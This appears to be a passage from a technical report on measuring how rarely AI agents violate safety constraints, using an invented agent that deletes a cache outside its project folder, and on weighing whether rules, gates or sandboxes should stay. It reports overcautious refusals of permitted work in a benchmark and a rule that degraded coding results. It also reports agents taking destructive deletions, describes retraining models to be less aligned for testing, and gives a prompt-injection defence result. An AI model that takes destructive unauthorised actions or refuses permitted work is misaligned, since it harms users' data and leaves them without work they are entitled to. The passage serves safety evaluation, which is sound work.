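The tester builds an altered model that commits the violation more often, runs it on the task, and records the probability of every token under both the altered and original models. For each run, the tester divides each token's probability under the original model by its probability under the altered model, then multiplies these ratios together. The product is the run's weight in the same estimate used for staged scenarios.

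Angell and colleagues build the altered model by activation steering. They average the model's internal activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, then add the difference, scaled by an adjustable factor, to the activations while the model writes. To keep the weights stable, they can mix in the original model's probabilities at each token, or switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. After the switch, every later ratio is exactly 1. In the two-word example, altering only the first 50 tokens would preserve 61% of the effective sample size, however long the rollout. For an agent, this suggests altering the model only at the step where it decides what to do about the full disk.

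On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They found similar reductions when estimating how often answers to harmless questions contained flattery or made-up facts. All of these tests used single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For conversations with several turns, the paper gives a formula that multiplies the ratios of all the turns, but reports no experiment.

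Yang and colleagues retrain the model with a method called Iterative Unalignment, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Violations are too rare at first for the training to reward them directly, so it rewards a surrogate, a quantity computed from the token probabilities that tends to rise as violations become more likely. In their example, an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, and the surrogate could be the probability of the delete command alone. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the software strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

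The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), in texts of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of one particular token. For such events on GPT-2 with probabilities below one in ten million, the method cut computing time by a factor of more than 800 on average, even counting the training. The accuracy targets were loose, and the strictest required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of about three of the true value.

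The savings were much smaller for events that needed three particular tokens, at most 35-fold if the order was fixed and 11-fold if it was not. Training was worthwhile only for those rarer than about one in 30,000. For one event with a probability of 0.0005, the same as that of the cautious agent's deletions, estimation took 11 times as much computing time as ordinary sampling would have. Training alone used 38,400 sampled texts for each single-token event. A tester who ran that many ordinary rollouts of the cautious agent would already expect to see about 20 deletions.

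A third approach, which avoids importance weights, blends the original model's scores at each token with those of a less safety-trained variant. The tester measures how often violations occur in several blends where they are fairly common, then extends the trend to the original model. The trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but this is only an observed pattern. The method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling to separate harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B answers at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answers. This comparison doesn't measure how accurate the estimated rates are.

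### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and spends more runs on promising partial rollouts. Suppose the cautious agent reaches a deletion in three stages. It looks for space outside its project folder, picks the old cache for removal, and deletes it without asking. If each stage has a probability of 0.08 once the agent has reached the one before, the probability of a deletion is

0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.000512

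The tester can estimate each factor separately:

1. Run the agent 300 times from the start, and save the state of every run that looks outside the folder. There will be about 24.
2. Restart from these states 300 times in total, with new random choices. The agent will pick the cache in about 24 of these runs, and the tester saves those states too.
3. Restart 300 times from the new states. About 24 of these runs will end in a deletion.
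4. Multiply the three rates: (24/300)³ = 0.000512.

These 900 partial rollouts give a relative standard error of about 35%. Ordinary sampling would need about 16,000 complete rollouts to match that, and 900 complete rollouts would have only a 37% chance of including any deletions.

The calculation assumes that the saved states of a stage are about equally promising. If 8% of the states that could be saved always lead to the next stage and the rest never do, the average is still 0.08, but there is a 14% chance that none of the 24 saved states is promising, which would make the estimate zero. Saving more states and restarting each less often reduces this risk. Splitting also can't help if the agent makes the whole decision in one step, because there is no partial progress to copy.

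*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version. The software generates many texts in parallel, each with a weight. At regular checkpoints, it groups the partial texts by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It then copies texts in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that every group has about the same number. The texts in each group share its total weight equally. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that contain the event. This estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped, but its precision depends on the grouping.

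The test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one opening, the probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 in 100,000. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the text, needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far needed 2.6 times as many, and random grouping more than five times as many. Even with the best grouping, estimates from single runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability.

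The researchers also ran activation steering on the same story. The spread of its estimates implies that it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, so the savings that Angell and colleagues found did not extend to this event. The method's developers might have tuned it better.

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its stages as it runs rather than in advance. It scores the partial results, sets a threshold that a convenient share of them pass, copies those, and repeats with a higher threshold until it reaches the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the internal activations of tiny models with one, two or four layers. Their models always choose the most likely token, so the rarity comes from the inputs and not from random choices. To use the method on an agent, the tester would need a score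 for how close an unfinished rollout is to a deletion, and the toxicity example shows that an obvious score can work worse than no score.

### Milestones and other routes

The three-stage calculation for the cautious agent is a milestone estimate, which multiplies the rates of passing a fixed series of steps. It works only if every deletion passes through those steps in order. Suppose that in another 0.0005 of rollouts, the cautious agent runs a package manager's clean-up command, which empties a cache outside the folder even though the agent never looked there. The true violation rate would then be about 0.001, but the milestone formula would still give 0.000512. The tester might not notice, because the 300 runs from the start have only a 14% chance of including such a deletion. The method of Liu and colleagues would count these deletions correctly on average, because it keeps some unpromising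 texts and weights them properly.

In an experiment with ten tasks that involved running commands and code, mostly with GPT-4o, milestone estimates were mostly accurate when a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were clearly too low because the agents had found solutions that skipped or reordered the milestones. For seven of the ten tasks, the true success rate was outside the 97.5% interval.

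The estimate also depends on where each stage starts. For one task with a true success rate of 1%, starting the second stage from a human-written solution to the first stage raised the estimate to 4.3%. Starting from states that the agent reached itself avoids this bias, but if few runs pass the first stage, the estimate depends heavily on how good those few are.

### Searching the likely rollouts

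A tester can also explore the possible rollouts systematically. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, describe BOA, which builds a tree of possible continuations a few tokens at a time. An AI judge scores the branches, and as they get longer the search favours those that look unsafe. When a branch contains a valid tool call, the software carries it out and continues from the result. The search covers only rollouts within a likelihood budget, meaning that their probability is at least a chosen fraction of what is typical for their length. The result is a safety score:

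safety score = (probability of safe rollouts in the budget) / (probability of all rollouts in the budget)

The researchers tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 72 tasks with tools. All four models behaved safely on 16 of these tasks when they always chose the most likely token. On those 16 tasks, the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, still had an average safety score of 0.88.

They also compared prompts with and without a defence on seven tasks in which a tool result contained text that tried to redirect the agent. A specific instruction not to trust such text raised the average score of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.40 to 0.83 and that of Qwen2.5 14B from 0.42 to 0.93. A more general safety instruction raised Qwen's score to 0.91 but lowered Llama's to 0.33. With only seven tasks and no error bars, the drop for Llama could be due to chance.

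The safety score leaves out all rollouts whose probability is below the budget's minimum, so one minus the score is not a violation rate. To include the cautious agent's deletions, that minimum would have to be about 1/2,000 of the typical probability or lower. The paper also describes its measured score as the share of explored rollouts that were safe. This differs from the formula because a search that prioritizes unsafe branches will explore more of them than their probability warrants.

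An advantage of BOA is that it uses the agent's actual sampling settings. For Llama these were a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a cut-off that discards the least likely tokens at each step. A deletion that depends on one very unlikely token may be impossible under such settings, even if it occurs when a tester samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, as Angell and colleagues did. A tester using any of these methods should therefore match the deployed agent's settings.

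### A missed route gives a confident underestimate

Suppose the cautious agent has two ways to delete the cache. It runs a delete command in 0.01% of rollouts and writes a clean-up script in 0.04%, for a total rate of 0.05%. The tester's altered model runs the delete command in 30% of rollouts but writes the script in 0.001%.

A test of 1,000 altered rollouts will contain about 300 deletions by command. If each has a weight of 1/3,000, the estimate is 0.0001, with equal weights and a relative standard error of 5%. In 99% of tests, the script never appears. In the other 1%, it usually appears once, with a weight of 40, and raises the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but almost every test gives an estimate that is a fifth of the true rate, with a narrow error bar.

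Defensive sampling, which nearly solved the same problem for late trigger states, helps much less here. Drawing a tenth of the rollouts from the original model lowers the largest possible weight to 10, but the script is rare under that model too, so it would still appear in only about 5% of tests.

Each family of methods can miss some routes to a violation. Steering may amplify only the kind of violation in its examples, and a surrogate may reward only one command. Splitting makes few copies of partial rollouts that look harmless, and a search may never reach those rollouts. Yang and colleagues recommend a surrogate that is too broad rather than too narrow, because a broad one wastes samples on harmless rollouts, whereas a narrow one can leave some violations almost unsampled. For the cautious agent, the surrogate should cover scripts and clean-up commands as well as the delete command.

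The problem also arises if the tester changes the definition of a violation after the test. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of very toxic stories with three methods, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the two methods that had aimed their sampling at very toxic stories underestimated the probability by about 60%. The weighted ensemble was within 14%, because it always samples from the original model.

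If the event isn't too rare, a batch of ordinary rollouts can reveal a route to it that was missed. The cautious agent would delete files about three times in 6,000 ordinary rollouts. If the true rate were 0.0001, the chance of seeing three or more deletions would be only 2%.

### Checking a method on events of known probability

For rarer events, the tester can try the method on harmless events whose probability is known. Yang and colleagues chose the appearance of a particular token v for this reason. The model computes the probability of v at every position, even if it then writes something else, so each ordinary text provides an estimate:

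estimate = sum of the probabilities that v comes next, over all positions up to the first appearance of v

Averaging this over many texts gives the probability that v appears at all. About a million texts were enough to estimate a probability of four in a billion with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting appearances would take about 100 billion texts to measure a probability of one in a billion to within 10%.

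A tester could use a rare word in the agent's commands in the same way. The check should use rollouts as long as the real ones, because the instability of the weights would not show up in short texts. It should also include an event that can happen in several ways. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an altered model to produce one token, then counted other tokens as the event too, and the error grew as they added alternatives.

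Ordinary sampling can check an estimate only if the failure is common enough for ordinary sampling to measure. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, but some estimates were far too low to confirm this way. For one request, they estimated the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer at five in a trillion. When another model reworded the request without changing its meaning, the estimate rose to 0.0015. Ordinary sampling supported the high estimates for reworded requests, but the estimate for the original request could be so low because the method missed a route to a harmful answer.

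The tester should repeat the whole estimate many times and look at the spread. The usual squared relative error is a poor way to score the estimates, because a method that always answers zero scores 1, while one that answers three times the true value gets a worse score of 4. Yang and colleagues instead measure how many powers of ten separate each estimate from the truth, which makes the error infinite for an estimate of zero. They report the error that 95% of the repeats stay below.

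Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores that remain finite at zero and let the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Without the adjustment for zeros, one member of the family is

score = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower scores are better. How heavily the score penalises underestimates can change which method does better. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method's tendency to overestimate gave it a better score than the newer method. With roughly equal penalties, the newer method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. A tester deciding whether an agent needs its safety rule would usually choose a score that penalises underestimates more.

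### Estimating the rate with and without the constraint

To estimate an ablation effect this way, the tester needs two violation rates, one with the constraint and one without. Estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten are not good enough. If a constraint lowers the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, both estimates could be one in 10,000, and the constraint would appear to have no effect. The altered model may also miss different routes to a violation with the constraint than without it, for example if the constraint stops the agent from running delete commands but not from writing scripts.

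A gate is the easiest case. If it ends the rollout when it blocks an action, the tester can estimate the violation rates with and without the gate from one set of weighted rollouts run without it. The tester adds up the weights of all violations to get the rate without the gate, then counts only the weights of violations the gate would have let through to get the rate with it. If the agent can try again after a block, the tester has to rerun the blocked rollouts from the point of the block. With splitting, a gate that acts only on the deletion itself doesn't change the first two stages, so the tester repeats only the third.

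For a prompt rule, the agent without the rule can serve as the altered model. In 200 staged rollouts without its rule, the first invented agent deletes the cache about 100 times. The tester can then compute how likely the model would have been to produce each rollout with the rule in its prompt. The weighted average estimates how often the rule fails. The 1,000 logged trigger states could only show that this rate was below 0.3%. However, an agent with the rule might wrongly conclude that the user has already agreed, and then delete the files. Without the rule, that reasoning would serve no purpose, so the sample would probably not include it. The same calculation works for a trained-in prohibition if the developer has a version of the model without it, but two separately trained models may differ so much that the weights become useless.

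The tester's access to the model determines which methods are possible. The table lists the methods with the largest reported savings and the kind of test those savings come from.

| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Saving over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Saved states | Tool-using agents | Not measured in these tests |
| BOA search | Token probabilities and control of sampling | Tool-using agents | Not measured |
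| Weighted ensemble | Control of partial texts; activations for the best version | Text | About 2-fold at 1 in 80,000 |
| Activation steering | Model weights | Text | 10- to 20-fold around 1 in 10,000 |
| Blending with a less safety-trained variant | Token scores of both models | Text | Up to 30-fold for sorting requests |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights and gradients | Text of 10 to 50 tokens | Over 800-fold below 1 in 10 million |
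| Adaptive splitting of activations | Activations and output layer | Tiny text models, rare inputs | Compared mainly with other special methods |
| Cross-entropy search | Choice of inputs | Maths problems, rare inputs | Up to 156-fold |

The savings are not directly comparable because the accuracy standards differ, and only the figure for Iterative Unalignment accounts for training an altered model. Kim and colleagues, whose search is in the last row, also found that models with almost the same benchmark accuracy can differ substantially in how often they fail.

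None of the methods that reweight rollouts from an altered model was tested on tool-using agents. They also need the probability of every token the model writes, including any reasoning before it acts, so a tester can't use them if the provider hides that reasoning. Splitting only requires saving the agent's state and restarting from it, so it is the most practical choice when the agent's model runs on someone else's servers.

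## Deciding whether to keep or remove the constraint

To decide whether a constraint should stay, a developer has to compare its ablation effect with what it costs and how much harm a violation does. Write c for the cost of the constraint per rollout and H for the cost of one violation. Removing the constraint saves c in every rollout and adds, on average, the ablation effect times H. Removal therefore pays only if

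ablation effect < c / H

Suppose the invented agent's rule costs $0.02 per rollout, because the model has to read extra text and users have to answer questions. A deletion outside the project folder costs $50,000 on average, because some of the files have no backup. The break-even rate is 0.02/50,000, or one deletion in 2.5 million rollouts.

By the rule of three, n clean rollouts without the rule put the deletion rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The ablation effect can't be larger than that rate, so a clean record supports removal if 3/n is less than c/H, which means

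n > 3H / c

For the invented agent, that is 7.5 million rollouts, which would take about 17 months on 100 machines at ten minutes each. The number of rollouts required is proportional to H, so testing a rule against minor damage takes far fewer. The last column of the table gives the number required if the developer uses an average instead of the bound.

| Cost of a violation | Break-even rate | Clean rollouts needed, 95% bound | Clean rollouts needed, posterior mean |
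|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 7.5 million | 2.5 million |

After n clean rollouts, the deletion rate has a posterior mean of 1/(n + 2) under a uniform prior. The expected loss is H times that mean, and it falls below two cents after about 2.5 million rollouts. A developer who only wants the lowest expected cost should use the mean, because the loss is proportional to the rate.

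Deciding by the mean lets the chance that the rate is far below break-even offset the chance that it is above. Under this prior, after 2.5 million clean rollouts there is still a 37% probability that removing the rule costs more than it saves. Deciding by the bound lowers this probability to 5% but takes three times as many rollouts. The mean also depends heavily on the prior, and under Beta(0.5, 0.5) only 1.25 million clean rollouts would be needed.

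The invented agent would meet neither requirement, because a deletion would occur after about 2,000 rollouts. Stress sampling gave an ablation effect of 0.0005, so removing the rule would save two cents per rollout but add an expected cost of $25. The rule should therefore stay, and it would be worth keeping even if a deletion cost only $41.

Keeping a rule takes much less evidence than removing it. One deletion in 3,220 ordinary rollouts leaves the deletion rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval that goes as low as one in 127,000. Even at that rate, the expected loss is $0.39 per rollout, about 20 times what the rule costs.

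### Weighing the two possible mistakes

A developer can remove a rule that the agent needs or keep one that it doesn't. Kaur uses the costs of two such mistakes to derive an evidence threshold, the likelihood ratio that a test result has to reach before anyone acts on it. Let L be the cost of wrongly removing the rule divided by the cost of wrongly keeping it. Using the probabilities after the test, removal has the lower expected cost when

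P(needed) × L ≤ P(not needed)

So the odds that the agent needs the rule must be at most 1/L. These odds are the prior odds, O₀, times the likelihood ratio, which gives

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O₀)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one and starts from even odds, which makes the threshold 0.01. Kaur sets the acceptable harm rate at half the elevated one. The regulator then needs 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

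The number of clean trials needed also depends on the regulator's prior. At an elevated rate of one in 1,000, a regulator who starts out thinking the model is nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe needs about 4,800, while one who starts with the opposite odds needs about 13,600. Someone also has to decide which rate is acceptable. In the middle case of the example, the acceptable rate is 0.0005, which would cost the invented agent's users $25 per rollout.

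For the invented agent, L is about 1,250, since wrongly removing the rule costs almost $25 per rollout and wrongly keeping it costs two cents. With even odds between a deletion rate of 0.0005 and a rate of zero, reaching the threshold takes about 14,300 clean rollouts. That is far below 7.5 million because the calculation considers only those two rates. An agent that deleted files in one of every 100,000 rollouts would have an 87% chance of passing this test, and without the rule it would cost its users $0.50 per rollout. The threshold is therefore suitable only if the developer has good reason to rule out rates between zero and 0.0005.

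### Harms without a price

When a harm can't sensibly be priced, such as the loss of the only copy of a patient's medical records, the developer can set a maximum tolerable rate and compare the upper bound with it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers express the risk they accept as a probability and a severity. Where they can't measure severity, they can describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example by accepting at most a 10% risk each year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the US regulator sets the limit itself, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

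AI developers seldom state how much risk they will accept. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures once a model can do certain things but don't specify how likely harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance and called its references to "acceptable" risk vague and discretionary.

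Suppose the developer tolerates a 1% chance per year that the agent destroys such medical records, and the agent does a million rollouts a year. The highest tolerable rate is then one violation per 100 million rollouts, and the developer would need 300 million ordinary rollouts with no violations to support it. If the records are within the agent's reach in only one rollout out of 100,000, the same limit works out to one violation per 1,000 such situations. The developer can test that with 3,000 staged rollouts, all with no violations, provided that the staged situations resemble the real ones.

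A rate below the maximum doesn't necessarily justify removing the constraint. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an unacceptable region of risk, a broadly acceptable one, and a region in between where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". By that standard, a developer in the middle region would keep an effective rule with few drawbacks even though the agent met the limit without it.

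### What constraints cost

If one incident is enough to add a rule but removing it takes millions of clean rollouts, the list of rules will only grow. A hundred rules at two cents each cost $2 per rollout, and some constraints cost much more.

Checks take time. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard model added 2.53 seconds per task, about 7% of the total time. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, that delay costs about two cents. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured delays from almost zero, for a guard that only matched fixed rules, to 22.8 seconds per task, for one that reasoned about every action.

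Guards can also stop legitimate work. In *DreamGuard* (2026), an agent succeeded on 49 of 52 harmless tasks without a guard and on 35 to 47 with a guard, depending on which of seven was used. The paper's own guard gave the best protection, with safe outcomes in 35 of 48 dangerous cases, compared with 9 without a guard. It was also one of four guards with which the agent completed only two fewer harmless tasks. The loss was smaller in one comparison in *MAS-Guard* (2026), where the success rate fell from 50.0% to 48.4% with the guard, a difference within the margin of error.

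*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in long simulated conversations. Over-refusal, where the agent refuses or obstructs a task that the policy permits, ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour, at 2%, and Mistral Large 3 the highest, at 58%, so more over-refusal did not mean safer behaviour. The study compares models, so it can't show how many refusals any one constraint causes.

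A rule can do damage that its author didn't foresee. Dhuri gave four coding agents a one-page file of rules for secure code. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One rule required a unique key for any request that might arrive twice, and Codex made parts of the program require that key where the task didn't call for it. The study found no real bugs of the kinds it checked for, with or without the file, so it couldn't measure the file's benefit.

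Users may also switch off a constraint that annoys them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed its permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Among business customers, users of the automatic gate submit about 25% more code changes than others. The comparison wasn't randomised, so more productive users may have adopted the gate sooner.

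These costs are a good reason not to demand 7.5 million ordinary rollouts before removing a rule, but they don't justify removing one just because a few hundred showed no difference. A developer can usually get better evidence from other kinds of tests.

### Evidence that can justify removal

A strong null result in trigger states needs far fewer rollouts. With a trigger rate of 0.001, the invented agent's break-even rate corresponds to a conditional effect of 0.0004, so 7,500 clean staged rollouts can replace 7.5 million ordinary ones. (Uncertainty about the trigger rate adds about 5% if the logs contain 1,000 trigger states.)

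This approach can't test trigger states that nobody listed. If they make up 2% of all trigger states, they occur in one in 50,000 rollouts. An agent that deleted files in more than 2% of those rollouts would still do more harm than the rule does. A clean result in the listed states is therefore weak grounds for removing the rule when the harm is this severe, unless the list is almost complete.

The developer can avoid this problem by making the forbidden action impossible. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox in which the operating system limits the agent's access to files and networks, which reduces the need for permission prompts. If the invented agent can't write outside its project folder, it doesn't need a rule against deleting files outside that folder. The tester should confirm that these deletions are blocked by trying every known route, including delete commands,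 scripts and package managers.

The proof covers only the routes that the sandbox controls. Anthropic writes in an engineering post about such limits that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in this area. A sandbox also blocks deletions that the user would have approved, and each new capability needs configuring.

A tested substitute can also justify removing a constraint. Before Anthropic made its automatic gate the default, it compared the gate with the paid testers who each saw one dangerous command. The gate blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that the gate allowed. This is strong evidence that the gate catches more than inattentive users do, at least for commands like these. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic says the gate can't replace careful human review of high-stakes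 infrastructure.

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the constraint it replaces. If the invented agent's rule prevents every deletion, replacing it with a gate that misses 17% of them would cost $4.25 per rollout. Removing the rule saves two cents per rollout, so even a gate that cost nothing to run would be worth using only if it missed at most one deletion in 1,250.

The developer can also lower H, for example by having the operating system move deleted files to a recovery folder. If restoring them costs $20 on average, the invented agent's expected loss without the rule falls to one cent per rollout. Removing the rule then saves money, even though the agent behaves no better.

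Whatever the reason for removing the rule, the developer can do it in stages. The developer first tests the agent on disposable machines with shadow logging. A small share of users then get the agent without the rule, while a gate blocks and records any attempted deletion outside the folder. In 10,000 rollouts, the invented agent would attempt about five such deletions, and the chance of seeing none is under 1%. Without the gate, those five deletions would cost about $250,000. The developer should decide in advance how many blocked deletions will end the trial. Zhao and colleagues warn that someone who chooses the margin or the definition of harm after seeing the results could choose whichever favours approval.

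### When to test again

A decision to remove a constraint applies to a particular model with particular tools and users. A new model may behave differently in the same trigger state, so the developer should repeat the staged rollouts before switching. To do this, the developer must know which model is running. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex ran its default model instead of the one specified in the study plan, and Google's Gemini CLI recorded two model names within a single step 62 times. Zhao and colleagues also note that a provider can change the model behind a fixed name, which makes earlier logs unreliable.

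New tools can give an agent new ways to violate the constraint. If the invented agent gains a package manager with a clean-up command, the earlier tests no longer cover every way it can delete files. The developer should also test again after removing another constraint, because that constraint may have been hiding the effect of this one.

New users may change the trigger rate without changing what the agent does in a trigger state. The developer can calculate in advance what increase would reverse the decision. With the recovery folder, the expected loss per rollout without the rule is t × 0.5 × $20, which is below two cents while t is below 0.002. A script can watch for full disks and the other known trigger states, and the developer should reconsider the rule if they become twice as common.

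### Reporting the result

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a test that found no harm. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found exact counts of both harms and trials for only one result, and no information about the dependence between trials.

Dhuri's report shows how to describe an uninformative result. Under the study plan, a verdict required at least 20 observations. The agents attempted something forbidden in three steps without the rules file and in two with it, but each comparison had only 15 runs per arm, so Dhuri reported "no verdict" instead of "no difference". In the main comparison of bugs, all 56 pairs tied at zero, which counted as inconclusive under the plan.

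Now consider an invented weak report about the agent's deletion rule:

> The agent ran 2,000 times without the rule and deleted nothing outside its project folder. The rule makes no difference and is safe to remove.

Suppose that the tester goes back to the logs and fills in the missing details.

| Item | What to report | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger count | Rollouts that reached a trigger state, for each arm | 0 |
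| Rollouts per arm | Rollouts with and without the constraint | 2,000 without the rule, 0 with it |
| Unit | What counts as one trial | The task, because its rollouts share a disk image |
| Dependence | How trials are related, and how the analysis accounts for this | 200 tasks with 10 rollouts each, analysed as 200 trials |
| Detector error | Missed violations and false alarms, with sample sizes | The script caught 20 of 20 planted deletions, so its sensitivity is at least 86%; it raised no alarms in the test |
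| Coverage of triggers | Kinds of trigger state tested, out of those known from deployment | 0 of 3 |
| Bound | The 95% upper bound, in the stated unit | At most 1.5% of rollouts contain a deletion that the script can detect |
| Claim | The strongest conclusion that the other items support | No evidence about behaviour in trigger states |

With a full disk in one task out of 1,000, a set of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of containing none. The test would probably have given the same result for an agent that always deletes the cache when the disk is full. An accurate conclusion would read:

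The script detected no deletions outside the project folder in 2,000 rollouts without the rule, covering 200 tasks. None of the rollouts involved a full disk, a conflicting library or a leftover lock file, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do in those situations. Even on tasks like the ones tested, the rate of detectable deletions could be as high as 1.5%. If each deletion costs $50,000, removing the rule saves money only if the rate is below one in 2.5 million. The rule will therefore stay in place, and the next test will cover all three situations with the rule removed.
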